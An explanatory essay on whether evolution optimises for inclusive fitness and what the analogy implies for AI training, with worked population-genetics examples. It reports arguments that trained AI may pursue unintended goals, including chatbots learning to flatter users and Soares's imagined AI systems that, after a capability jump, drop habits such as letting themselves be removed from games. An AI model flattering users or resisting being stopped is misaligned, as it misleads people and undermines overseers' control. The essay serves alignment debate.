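# Does evolution have a goal? Inclusive fitness, other targets, and the comparison with AI training

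## The argument from evolution and the meaning of fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common over generations. Biologists call a variant's success at leaving copies its fitness. The argument here concerns inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), an organism's effect on how many copies of its genes are passed on, both through its own offspring and through its relatives, weighted by closeness of kinship. Writers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have long treated human evolution as evidence about the training of AI systems. They argue that evolution shaped humans for IGF but produced creatures who pursue other things, and that training may likewise produce AI systems that pursue things other than what they were trained for.

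Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection optimised the ancestors of humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness, and that includes the humans who understand what it is.
3. AI training also optimises for something, and it resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to hold.
4. So an AI system trained on X may not pursue X.

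The clause about understanding matters because nobody had the concept of IGF before the twentieth century, so it proves little that a medieval farmer did not aim at it. A better test is a biologist who knows what IGF is and still uses contraception and gives money to strangers. Premise 3 often goes unstated. Premises 1 and 2 together describe what one can call selection-misalignment, where a process selects for X and produces an agent that pursues Y. The term does not require the process to have a goal, because "selects for" means only that some property determined which variants spread.

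### What AI training involves

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that the weights start out random. Each time the model produces an output, an automated procedure adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable, and it repeats this billions of times. The procedure is usually gradient descent, and the score it improves is the training objective, which engineers express as either a loss to reduce or a reward to increase.

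Nobody writes a trained model's behaviour by hand, and as Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a person can stare at 500 billion weights without learning what conduct they encode. Training can therefore fail in two ways. The objective may misstate what the designers want, for instance because the people who rate answers reward flattery. Or the objective may be fine, but the trained system may pursue something else that correlated with a good score during training. Researchers call this second failure inner misalignment, and it is the one the evolutionary argument concerns. In that argument, IGF corresponds to the training objective, and human motives correspond to whatever the model ends up pursuing.

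### The argument from 2007 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the first two premises in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He begins by asking why, if selection favours traits only for their effect on IGF, it did not produce creatures who care only about IGF. Yudkowsky thinks such creatures are possible in principle. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps reproduction, and would stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. They would see no point in sex with birth control. Women past childbearing would look after their grandchildren until they became a net drain on the family, and would then kill themselves.

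Yudkowsky's answer is mostly that animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason several steps ahead. No early animal could work out that fat eaten now would get a child through the winter, so genes that made fat taste good spread instead. Taste follows closely on behaviour, so an animal can learn from it, but its connection with reproduction is distant. When the ancestors of humans did acquire general reasoning, they used it to pursue the rewards they already responded to. This took a much smaller change to the brain than replacing all those rewards with a single aim would have. Humans therefore ended up with many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

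The essay draws no lesson for AI. In its first premise, Yudkowsky claims inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) as the sole criterion only within each species' evolution. Foxes evolve to catch rabbits and rabbits evolve to escape foxes, so there are "as many evolutions as species".

Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky restated the argument in machine-learning terms in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) would kill everyone. He calls inclusive reproductive fitness an "outer loss function" and argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not put a representation of that function inside the system, or make the system keep pursuing it once circumstances change. His evidence is humans, the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence.

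Two further points in the list go beyond the 2007 essay. The first is that humans departed from the supposed target late, with contraception and a burst of other technology rather than with farming, and too quickly for selection to respond. The second is an asymmetry between beliefs and aims. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and suffers for them, so the outer process can correct the beliefs, but aims that merely coincide with the target in familiar conditions bring no such penalty until conditions change. Yudkowsky concludes from this that capabilities generalise further than alignment, the match between a system's aims and the intended ones.

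This asymmetry is worth debating even without the example of evolution, which is a single historical case and so gives weak support for a general law. The 2022 version also relies most heavily on premise 1, with Yudkowsky writing that selection optimised hominids "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else".

The same year, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the comparison in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) to predict that AI systems will reach a point where their abilities start to work well far outside the conditions of training. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His "central analogy" is with apes, which eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good. An ape cannot eat for the sake of IGF because it cannot do the reasoning, so its behavior at that stage doesn't show what it would do if it could. Its descendants can do the reasoning, but they invent condoms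 and resist anyone who proposes to replace their enjoyment of food with a calculation.

Soares illustrates this with an imagined company that trains AI systems in many video games. The systems learn to follow objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to leave the landscape of Minecraft intact. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the systems suddenly become much more capable and lose these good habits. Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think effectively, so learning systems tend to converge on good thinking, but nothing comparable pulls them towards any particular aim. Soares grants that human designers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee trouble and change the training. Much of the disagreement with critics is about how much better that chance is.

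Yudkowsky and Soares then put the argument before a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". Their main example is food. As AI Frontiers summarises the chapter, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food survived more often, but the preference that spread was for sweetness, and their descendants went on to make sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no nutritional value. The 2007 argument was about why selection failed to install its own criterion, while the book puts at least as much emphasis on the fact that nobody could have predicted what selection would install instead. Soares said in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them became a big one after a "technological upgrade".

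*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the mechanism using squirrels. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a squirrel can store nuts without knowing that winter is coming. Ancestors with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and the urge spread. A squirrel would need concepts of winter, eating and mating to store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but its ancestors had to survive winter before any such brain existed. They argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whichever score-improving behavior is easiest to reach. They suspect this is how chatbots came to flatter their users, since "help the person" and "get the person's approval" fit much of the training data equally well.

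The supplement describes passing on genes as a "single, unified objective", but adds in a footnote that natural selection is not a particularly simple or unified process. These statements are compatible, because a messy process can have a single criterion, but the dispute is over whether natural selection has one.

Many people want children, and *A lot of people want kids*, another page of the supplement, addresses this objection to premise 2. It points out that people compete much harder for promotions and university places than for the chance to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks humans maximise their offspring, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that maximising offspring was the wrong standard to begin with.

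Clara Collier complains in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the core of the authors' story has not changed since 2008, although today's AI systems are nothing like the ones Yudkowsky had in mind then. Defenders can answer that an argument about optimisation in general should still apply when the machinery changes. But that answer depends entirely on premise 3, which critics have challenged. Kraus notes that no engineer oversaw evolution, pausing it to run tests and make changes. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training with the work of animal breeders. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that selection could never point human motives at the concept of IGF, whereas current AI systems acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Others reject the sharp left turn itself. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review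 of the exchange, lists replies by Quintin Pope (2023), who denies in his title that evolution provides any evidence for it, and Beren Millidge (2024), who reverses Soares's slogan in his title to say that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

All of these critics could accept premise 1. Another objection is to premise 1 itself, and judging that objection requires knowing what fitness is.

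### Absolute and relative fitness

Selection requires variation, inheritance, and some link between the variation and the number of copies a variant leaves. Many genes come in alternative versions, called alleles. Suppose one allele makes squirrels slightly keener to hide nuts. If the keener squirrels leave more young, and the young inherit the allele, a larger share of the next generation will carry it, whether or not any squirrel intends this.

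Biologists put numbers on the process in several ways. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define absolute fitness as the number of surviving offspring that an individual can expect to produce over one complete life cycle. Relative fitness compares types with one another. For present purposes it is a type's absolute fitness divided by the average for the population, and it decides whether the type's share grows:

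next share = present share × (fitness of the type ÷ average fitness)

Suppose an asexual population has 100 members of each of two types, with absolute fitness 3 and 4. After one generation there are 300 of the first type and 400 of the second. The average fitness is 3.5, so the fitter type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.571. The other type's share falls to about 0.429, even though its numbers have tripled.

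If the fitnesses are instead 0.3 and 0.4, the hundred of each become 30 and 40, and the population is on its way to extinction. The shares are still 0.429 and 0.571, so relative fitness is the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues count this among the limits of models that use relative fitness, because the modeller fixes the population's size from outside and it does not shrink however badly the whole population does. Smith and colleagues add that relative fitness does not allow comparison between populations. It therefore cannot be used to judge whether humans have done well as a species.

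Absolute fitness alone does not determine what will spread, because chance matters a great deal while a new mutation is rare. Under standard simplifying assumptions, a mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, so one that raises fitness by 1 per cent will still die out about 98 times in 100.

The speed of reproduction also matters. If members of a type give birth at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time and die at a rate of 0.1, they leave an average of two offspring per lifetime, and the type's numbers grow at a rate of 0.1. If both rates double, they still leave two offspring per lifetime, but the growth rate doubles to 0.2, which is an advantage when a population is recovering from a disaster. Different measures of fitness are useful for different questions, and Smith and colleagues do not claim that evolution maximises any of them.

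### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

A worker ant that never breeds seems to pose a problem for a theory that explains traits by how they help organisms survive and reproduce. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, introduces this problem using non-reproducing members of insect colonies. The biologist W. D. Hamilton offered the classic solution in 1964. An allele can spread through its bearer's relatives as well as its bearer's offspring, because relatives are likely to carry copies of it.

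The relevant quantity is relatedness, which depends on the variation two creatures share within a breeding population, not on the total proportion of genes they have in common. Chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a human's genes, by the figure in Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter*, but they are not close kin in this sense. A variant in one person's genome has a 50 per cent chance of also being in that person's full sister through shared inheritance, so their relatedness is one half. For first cousins it is one eighth.

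Hamilton's rule is that an allele for helping a relative tends to spread when

rb > c

where r is the relatedness of the two, b is the number of extra offspring that the relative has because of the help, and c is the number that the helper gives up.

Suppose an animal forgoes one offspring (c = 1), and this lets its full sister raise three more (b = 3). Then rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than c, so the allele spreads. This follows from counting copies of the allele. The lost offspring would have carried it with probability one half, so the sacrifice removes half a copy on average. The sister carries it with probability one half and passes it to each of her young with probability one half, so each extra niece or nephew adds a quarter of a copy on average, and all three add three quarters. The allele therefore gains a quarter of a copy overall. If the sister had raised only one more,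 rb would have been 0.5 and the allele would have become rarer. If the animal made the same sacrifice for a first cousin, the allele would spread only if the cousin raised more than eight extra offspring.

Inclusive fitness applies this sum to everything an organism does. It leaves out the offspring that relatives would have had anyway, so a woman with twelve nephews has raised her inclusive fitness through them only if something she did helped them to be born or to survive. Hardly anyone could calculate their own inclusive fitness, which is one reason it would be an odd motive for a human to have. Biologists have traditionally treated it as a property of the organism. Smith and colleagues note that one can equally treat it as a property of a genetic lineage, the line of gene copies that descends from one mutation, averaged over the possible outcomes for that lineage.

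### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that states the effect of selection in very general terms. In its simplest form it is

change in average trait = Cov(W, z) ÷ average W

where z is the value of some trait, W is absolute fitness, and Cov(W, z) is their covariance, a measure of how far the two go up and down together. If individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, the covariance is positive and the average of the trait rises. The full equation has a second term for changes in transmission, such as mutation, which drops out when offspring copy their parents exactly.

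The two types with fitness 3 and 4 are a simple example. Let z be 0 for the first type and 1 for the second, so that the average of z is the second type's share, 0.5. The first type is 0.5 below average in both fitness and z, and the second is 0.5 above average in both, so the product of the two differences is 0.25 for each type. Because the types are equally common, the covariance is the plain average of these products, 0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 3.5 gives 0.071, so the second type's share rises from 0.5 to 0.571, as in the direct calculation.

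Price's equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of average and covariance, so no observation could refute it. It holds for anything that one can sort into parents and offspring and then count. The two types could be alleles, strains of cell within one body, or kinds of species that split into daughter species at different rates. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so it gives no reason to treat any one of them as the real target of selection.

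### Why this target?

The objection is that if selection acts on genes, cells, organisms, groups and species, then naming inclusive genetic fitness as *the* thing humans were optimised for looks like a choice by the person telling the story. That choice affects the lesson. About 8.3 billion humans are alive, so if the target was the spread of the species, humans look more like a success of optimisation than a failure. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell measures fitness by the number of copies of the genes that define humans and concludes that humans are "enormously successful". If one accepts that, the single historical case, human evolution, points to the opposite conclusion from the one Yudkowsky and Soares draw.

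This dispute has produced four positions. The first is that selection within a population favours whatever raises a gene's share of that population, and that humans do not pursue this. The second, which Kaj Sotala put into the title of a 2023 post, is that fitness measures the strength of selection and is not its target. On this view, selection favours particular traits, such as a liking for sugar. The third is that the target is the spread of a species or of life. Cannell's verdict fits this view, and Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection* broadens it to the idea that selection favours whatever tends to exist. The fourth is that the biological record does not determine a single target, so anyone who names one has chosen it.

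## The view that selection favours a gene's share of its population

Those who say that selection favours a gene's share of its population point to what selection changes. An organism keeps the same genes until it dies. The gene pool, meaning all the alleles in a breeding population, outlasts it, and selection makes some of those alleles more common and others rarer. Some definitions already contain this idea. CARTA's *Selection*, a glossary entry from a research centre on human origins, defines selection as a change in allele frequency over time that arises because alleles replicate at different rates. Frequency here means share, so an allele that half of a population carries has a frequency of 0.5 whether the population numbers a thousand or a billion.

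In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky gives a further reason for counting shares. A complex organ depends on many genes, and a new gene that improves it is useful only if the others are reliably present. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, distributed at random among organisms. If each gene has a frequency of 50 per cent, only about one organism in a thousand has all ten, so an eleventh gene that works only with the full set will almost never help. If each has a frequency of 99 per cent, about nine organisms in ten have the full set. The number of copies alone doesn't show how reliably a gene is present, since a million copies are plenty in a population of a million but close to useless in a population of a billion. This is a strong point in favour of counting shares, because the argument about AI concerns the process that designed human brains, which are complex organs.

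It also explains why Yudkowsky counts "as many evolutions as species". A fox allele can displace only another allele at the same place in the fox genome. It may lead foxes to eat more rabbits, but it cannot take over any part of the rabbit gene pool. Yudkowsky claims that only a gene's share counts within each pool. In his example from *Thou Art Godshatter*, steel skin is no advantage to an organism that ends up with 1 per cent less reproductive capacity.

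TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous writer, made the same claim in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing against Jacob Cannell, who had scored humans by their total number of gene copies. TekhneMakre replied that all selection does is promote genes that increase their relative frequency in the reproducing population, and used two imaginary genes to show how the two measures differ.

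### Gene A and gene B

Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of A makes every organism in the species, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. TekhneMakre concludes that A spreads to the whole species, even if this drives the species extinct, and that B disappears.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in a population where each organism has one copy of the gene in question. Let p be the share of organisms that carry A. Suppose that non-carriers leave 1.2 − 0.4p offspring on average, and that carriers leave 1.05 times as many. When A is rare, everyone leaves about 1.2 offspring and the population grows by almost 20 per cent a generation. As A spreads, everyone's output falls. The rule for relative fitness then gives A's share in the next generation:

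next p = 1.05p ÷ (1 + 0.05p)

The factor 1.2 − 0.4p cancels because it multiplies the offspring of carriers and non-carriers alike. The odds of A (the number of carriers divided by the number of non-carriers) therefore grow by 5 per cent every generation, however much harm A does. If A starts with a share of 1 per cent, the result is as follows.

| Generation | A's share | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average offspring |
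|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.196 | 1.256 | 1.197 |
| 50 | 10% | 1.158 | 1.216 | 1.164 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.972 | 1.020 | 0.9995 |
| 150 | 94% | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| 188 | 99% | 0.804 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

After about 100 generations A passes 57 per cent, and the population, which would have kept growing without A, begins to shrink. A keeps spreading at the same pace and reaches 99 per cent by about generation 188. By then the population is losing about 16 per cent of its members each generation, which halves it every four generations.

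For gene B, suppose that carriers leave 1/1.05 as many offspring as non-carriers, and that everyone's output is scaled by 0.8 + 0.4p, where p is now B's share. A population of only carriers would grow by 14 per cent a generation, and one with no carriers would shrink by 20 per cent. But B's share falls from any starting point. It falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent in 47 generations. Falling from 99 per cent to 1 per cent takes 188 generations, and the population starts to shrink after about 88 of them.

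Hamilton's rule leads to the same conclusion. B's carriers bear a cost c, and the benefit b goes to organisms that are no more likely than average to carry B. Their relatedness r in the rule is therefore zero, so rb cannot exceed c. Yudkowsky's criterion, IGF, fits with TekhneMakre's in the same way. Helping kin adds to IGF because it raises the share of the genes that cause the help.

One commenter who agreed with TekhneMakre offered to change sides if anyone could show, by simulation or argument, that B becomes common under these conditions. Another raised a better objection. A gene that reached a share of 100 per cent while cutting the population from a million to ten would get a perfect score on the relative measure. If the last ten then died, the measure would be undefined, since there would be no population left. A defender can reply that relative frequency describes which allele replaces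 which, and that extinction is a failure only by an outside standard. That reply is sound, but it makes the share look less like a goal, because something that aimed to spread A would presumably avoid destroying every copy of it.

TekhneMakre later accepted much of this. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an October 2023 dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped describing evolution as having a utility function (a ranking of possible futures that an agent acts on) and proposed the term "selection-misalignment" instead. TekhneMakre thinks the original argument still holds after this change.

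### Which process designed humans?

Cannell answered the example by treating genes and species as separate replicators. On this account, A may fail in the long run if it is too successful, which creates pressure for species-level defences. TekhneMakre replied that the vast majority of the selection that shaped organisms has taken place inside gene pools, without denying that species differ in success.

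The dialogue explains this by distinguishing two processes. "General Evolution" is the tendency for patterns that make more of themselves, including genes and memes, to become common. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of one chain of species, from the first life form to a single species alive today. TekhneMakre holds that Lineage Evolution is the right one to compare with AI training, because at each step, genes that became more common in the next generation replaced those that did not. General Evolution contributed little to the design of the human brain.

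This is the best reply to the charge of arbitrariness. It picks the target according to which process produced human design, and biologists can investigate that without first deciding whether humans are a success. TekhneMakre adds a warning about choosing the target afterwards. Someone could run a large search, look at an extreme result, and claim that the search had been for that result, which would make misalignment impossible by definition. Cannell rejects the comparison, arguing that some species have always left more descendants than others. The reply to the charge of arbitrariness depends on those differences having contributed little to human design, which is a question of fact.

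### Full niches and growing populations

TekhneMakre assumes in the example that the species lives in a niche of fixed capacity, an environment that supports only so many of its members, so one allele can add copies only if another loses them. While the species has room to grow, TekhneMakre says, selection comes closer to favouring a larger number of copies, but the species soon fills the space and competition is zero-sum again.

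The condition is stricter than the example needs. In the version worked out above, the population has no ceiling and grows for about a hundred generations, and A gains on its rival throughout. A's harm to the species does not affect its share, because carriers and non-carriers suffer the harm equally whether or not the niche is full.

Growth does change which traits bring an advantage. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, compares two types of asexual organism that live for two seasons and leave two offspring each. Early breeders have one offspring in each season, and late breeders have both in the second. Starting with one newborn of each type and no limits on growth, there are 144 early breeders and 32 late breeders after ten seasons. After thirty seasons there are about 2.2 million and 33,000, so early breeders make up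 99 per cent of the total. Here the type that multiplies fastest also gains the largest share, so early breeders do better by both Cannell's measure and TekhneMakre's.

They can also agree under crowding. Suppose one type levels off at 1,000 organisms in some habitat, and a mutant type living there alone would level off at 1,100. At a population of 1,000, members of the older type only just replace themselves, while the mutants slightly more than replace themselves. As the mutants multiply, they push the total above 1,000, and the older type dwindles. Baldini concludes that selection here maximises the size of the population that the habitat can sustain. This result seems to support the total, under the assumption, which he states openly, that crowding depends on how many organisms there are and not on the mix of types among them. Gene A violates that assumption because its carriers do more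 damage to everyone than non-carriers do.

Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give a simple model in which it lowers average fitness. Suppose one type always has a fitness of 1, and the other has a fitness of 1.2 minus 0.4 times its share of the population. The second type does better until it makes up half the population, when both have a fitness of 1 and the change stops. Average fitness peaks at 1.025 when the second type's share is 25 per cent. Selection then raises that share to 50 per cent, and average fitness falls back to 1.

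A gene's spread can also make the population larger. In another model that Svensson and Connallon discuss, two types that use entirely different resources can sustain a population twice as large as either could alone. They also note that in a population that survives and stays stable, crowding eventually brings average fitness to the level at which individuals just replace themselves, so lasting harm or benefit appears in the population's size. A gene's share can therefore rise while the population grows, shrinks or dies out.

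### Yudkowsky's case against larger targets

*Evolving to Extinction* attacks the common assumption that selection works for the good of the species. Its main evidence is the sex ratio. Yudkowsky imagines two groups on either side of a mountain. Mothers in one have two sons and two daughters, and mothers in the other have one son and three daughters. Because one male can father many children, the second group has 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren. If selection favoured the growth of the group, we would expect most babies to be girls.

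But every child has one father and one mother, so males contribute as many genes to the next generation as females do. If males are scarce, each male contributes more on average than each female. If other mothers have one son for every ten daughters, and one mother has only sons, each of her sons will have about ten times as many children as a neighbour's daughter. Genes for having sons then spread until parents invest equally in the two sexes. Human births are close to that balance, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that selection between individuals has far outweighed selection between groups. He notes that the theory predicts equal investment rather than equal numbers, so if a son took half as much investment to raise as a daughter, there should be twice as many sons. He doubts that the investment needed for each sex differed much in hunter-gatherer families.

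Two of his other cases are closer to gene A and gene B. In the first, a "Frodo gene" leads its carrier to die to save the whole species. The survivors include all the non-carriers, so each rescue makes the gene rarer. Once the gene is gone, the next threat wipes out the species. In the second, a set of genes lets its carriers copy their DNA perfectly. They avoid harmful mutations, and because the species is sexual, their descendants can still acquire helpful mutations that arise in others. Perfect copying spreads to the whole population, new mutations stop, and the species cannot adapt to the next ice age. Yudkowsky also cites a real example from mice, in which a gene on the male sex chromosome spreads by causing its carriers to father only sons.

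These cases show that selection within a population can ruin it. They don't show how often this happens, or whether selection between populations ever prevents it. Yudkowsky takes up the second of these questions in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), which looks back at a dispute among biologists. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. The difficulty is that if some foxes have fewer cubs, the uneaten rabbits go to the cubs of all the other foxes. Restraint can spread only if enough of the benefit reaches other foxes with the gene for it, and Yudkowsky gives the condition as

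C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is the cost to the fox that holds back, B is the benefit to others, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness between a fox and a randomly chosen neighbour. This is Hamilton's rule with both sides divided by the benefit. If restraint costs a fox one cub and saves four cubs for its neighbours, those neighbours must on average be closer kin than half-siblings.

Yudkowsky cites a simulation to show how demanding the conditions for altruism to survive are. In the simulation, altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, a group made up only of altruists is twice as fit as a group with none, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20 per cent of the dead. Altruism and selfishness coexist under these conditions. Selfishness takes over completely if the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss doubles to 6 per cent, and it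 takes over or comes close if the benefit halves. When the fitness loss is above 10 per cent, altruism survives only if groups have about five members.

One reader objected that elephants and lions do restrain their breeding, since they have far fewer young than frogs. Yudkowsky answered that an animal may leave more surviving descendants by producing four large eggs than eight small ones. That kind of restraint benefits the parent, not neighbours who compete for the same food.

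His broader complaint is that the group selectionists began with an outcome they found beautiful, a balance between predators and prey, and then looked for a reason why selection would produce it. When an experimenter selected insect populations for small numbers, the adults started eating eggs and larvae. This is a reason to be suspicious of a proposed target that makes the history of life look like a success, though suspicion about motives can't show that the target is wrong.

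Yudkowsky also concedes that once a population has any neighbourhood structure, some selection between groups follows, and mathematics that leaves it out will be wrong. He adds that mechanisms for enforcing cooperation "change the game entirely". In the comments, an economist who edited the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* directed him to a 2004 issue that set out the conditions for selection at higher levels. Yudkowsky replied that he had already acknowledged the revival of group selection. His concession matters for the first premise of the argument about AI. If he is right about group selection, his claim that selection optimised humans for one thing "and nothing else" is too strong, and the defensible version is that other kinds of selection contributed little.

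### Relative to what?

*Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* (2024), a forum post, questions whether the theory of selection implies anything about shares. It argues that the theory says only that what reproduces becomes more prevalent. The amount of DNA on Earth has no fixed limit, and an allele could in principle leave more copies by helping its species to take resources from other species. Evolution within sexual species does seem to favour a larger share of the species over a larger absolute number of descendants, but the post argues that this observation comes from outside the theory. It suggests that sexual reproduction is responsible, and that natural selection produced competition within sexual species, which has a narrower target than natural selection does. AI researchers use the term mesa-optimiser for an optimiser produced by another optimisation process. Evolution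 would then supply two examples, since natural selection led to sexual competition and sexual competition led to human values.

A commenter who knew the biology replied that theorists have not neglected the issue. The commenter said that the growth of a whole population belongs to ecology, and that work on density-dependent selection, in which fitness varies with crowding, already connects ecology with evolutionary theory. The post's author answered that this work still measures success relative to some baseline. The commenter pointed out that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness, and that when population size is constant, relative fitness is just another way of writing the same quantities. When the size varies, models may need the absolute numbers. For instance, Lively (2012) models alleles that make organisms less sensitive to competition, and finds that the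 strength of selection on them changes as the population grows.

The biologist also mentioned a model by H. Allen Orr in which extra offspring bring diminishing returns, as one would expect if selection favours a larger share of the population. Suppose a rival type leaves 100 young every year. A type that also leaves 100 has half of each year's young. A type that alternates between 50 and 150 has the same average output, but its share alternates between a third and three fifths, which averages about 47 per cent. In *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, Orr (2007) compares this advantage of steady output to investors' risk aversion.

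The post is wrong about one part of this, because the type that leaves more offspring per head gains share by simple arithmetic, in asexual bacteria as much as in foxes. TekhneMakre likewise says that the example of A and B does not depend on sex. But arithmetic does not determine which organisms to count as the population. One could measure an allele's share among the foxes of one valley, among all foxes, or among all animals that eat rabbits, and it might rise by one measure and fall by another. Interbreeding gives a sexual species a natural boundary, because it continually mixes the alleles within the species and keeps others out. Bacteria have no such boundary, and even among foxes a mountain range can divide one gene pool into several that seldom mix.

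## The view that fitness measures selection and is not its target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments, such as thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur once the climate warms. Fitness, on this view, measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time. Saying that evolution "optimises for fitness" therefore adds nothing, because whatever trait selection spreads has the higher fitness by definition. An allele's share depends on which organisms one counts as the population, but this objection would remain even if everyone agreed on that.

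Sotala skimmed two evolutionary biology textbooks and found that neither described evolution as optimising for fitness, and that they warned against thinking of it as an agent. A light skim is weak evidence, as Sotala more or less admits. One commenter added that a warning against imagining evolution as a person doesn't rule out analysing it as an optimiser. Sotala's argument depends much more on an example about breeding moths.

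### The moth breeder

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths owns 100 moths. One gene affects their colour, and each moth has two copies of it. The light allele makes up 0.6 of the copies and the dark allele 0.4. The breeder lets a moth breed if it looks pale enough. All the moths with two light alleles do, as do three quarters of those with one of each allele and half of those with two dark alleles, perhaps because other genes or the surroundings also affect colour. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each carrying one allele.

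| Moth's alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele started with 120 copies and passed on 5,400, so its fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45. The dark allele started with 80 and passed on 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. The light allele's share rises from 0.6 to 5,400 ÷ 8,000 = 0.675. The rule for relative fitness gives the same answer, since the average fitness is 40 and 0.6 × 45 ÷ 40 = 0.675. If the breeder continues, average fitness also rises, because more of the moths in each generation pass inspection.

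Sotala finds it odd to say that this breeder is optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how much the breeder favours one allele over the other. If the breeder came to prefer dark moths, the figures would change even though the moths and the formula stayed the same. For example, if all the moths with two dark alleles could breed, along with three quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two light alleles, the light allele's fitness would drop to 30 and the dark allele's would rise to 42.5.

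Sotala then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see. The equations stay the same, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for a colour, or "more abstractly" for a colour that fits the environment.

In the comments on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, the reader leogao rejects this last step. A breeder first prefers a colour, then arranges matters so that this colour has the higher fitness. In a wood, the soot and the birds come first, and the colour that spreads is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce. leogao accepts that lightness is the natural description of the breeder's target, but thinks survival and reproduction are closer to the target in the wild than any list of colours.

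This is a good objection, and Sotala's more abstract description partly supports it, since a colour that fits the environment helps its bearer survive there. Someone predicting the colour of moths in an unfamiliar wood would do better to ask which colour survives than to consult a record of past colours. But Sotala is still right about how selection acts on a moth. Birds eat a moth because they can see it, not because it has low fitness. Both points matter for an argument about the origin of human motives, because fitness explains which motives spread, but people inherited the motives themselves.

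### When the favoured trait changes

Sotala's second argument is that selection has no single trait to optimise, because the favoured trait keeps changing. The peppered moth is the standard example. The pale form was once the norm in England, but a dark form spread during the Industrial Revolution, when pollution killed the lichen on trees and soot blackened the bark. *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value* reviews field experiments by Kettlewell, who found strong selection against pale moths in polluted woods and against dark moths in clean ones. Pollution fell after the Clean Air Acts of the 1950s, and the pale form recovered. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, describe a rapid reversal since 1970. They also note that sceptics had questioned the role of birds, which led Michael Majerus to run new experiments.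 Sotala's argument depends only on the reversal, whatever caused it.

In the moths' case, the change came from outside. Sotala's bacterial example, from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick, shows that selection can also undo its own results. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their rivals, along with an antidote that protects them. Once they have killed the vulnerable bacteria, the toxin is a waste of energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. When no bacteria make the toxin, the antidote is a waste too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These bacteria are vulnerable to the toxin, so the cycle can start again.

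Laboratory work on the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* supports the cycle's main steps. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that in each of three growth media, a strain that neither produced the toxin nor resisted it grew fastest, a resistant strain came second and a toxin-producing strain came last. Both traits therefore slow growth, as the cycle requires. But the cycle's last step is harder than Sotala suggests. According to *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, toxin producers rarely do well in a well-mixed environment when scarce, because other bacteria share the benefit of the killing. On a surface such as an agar plate, a producer can clear the space around itself and then occupy it.

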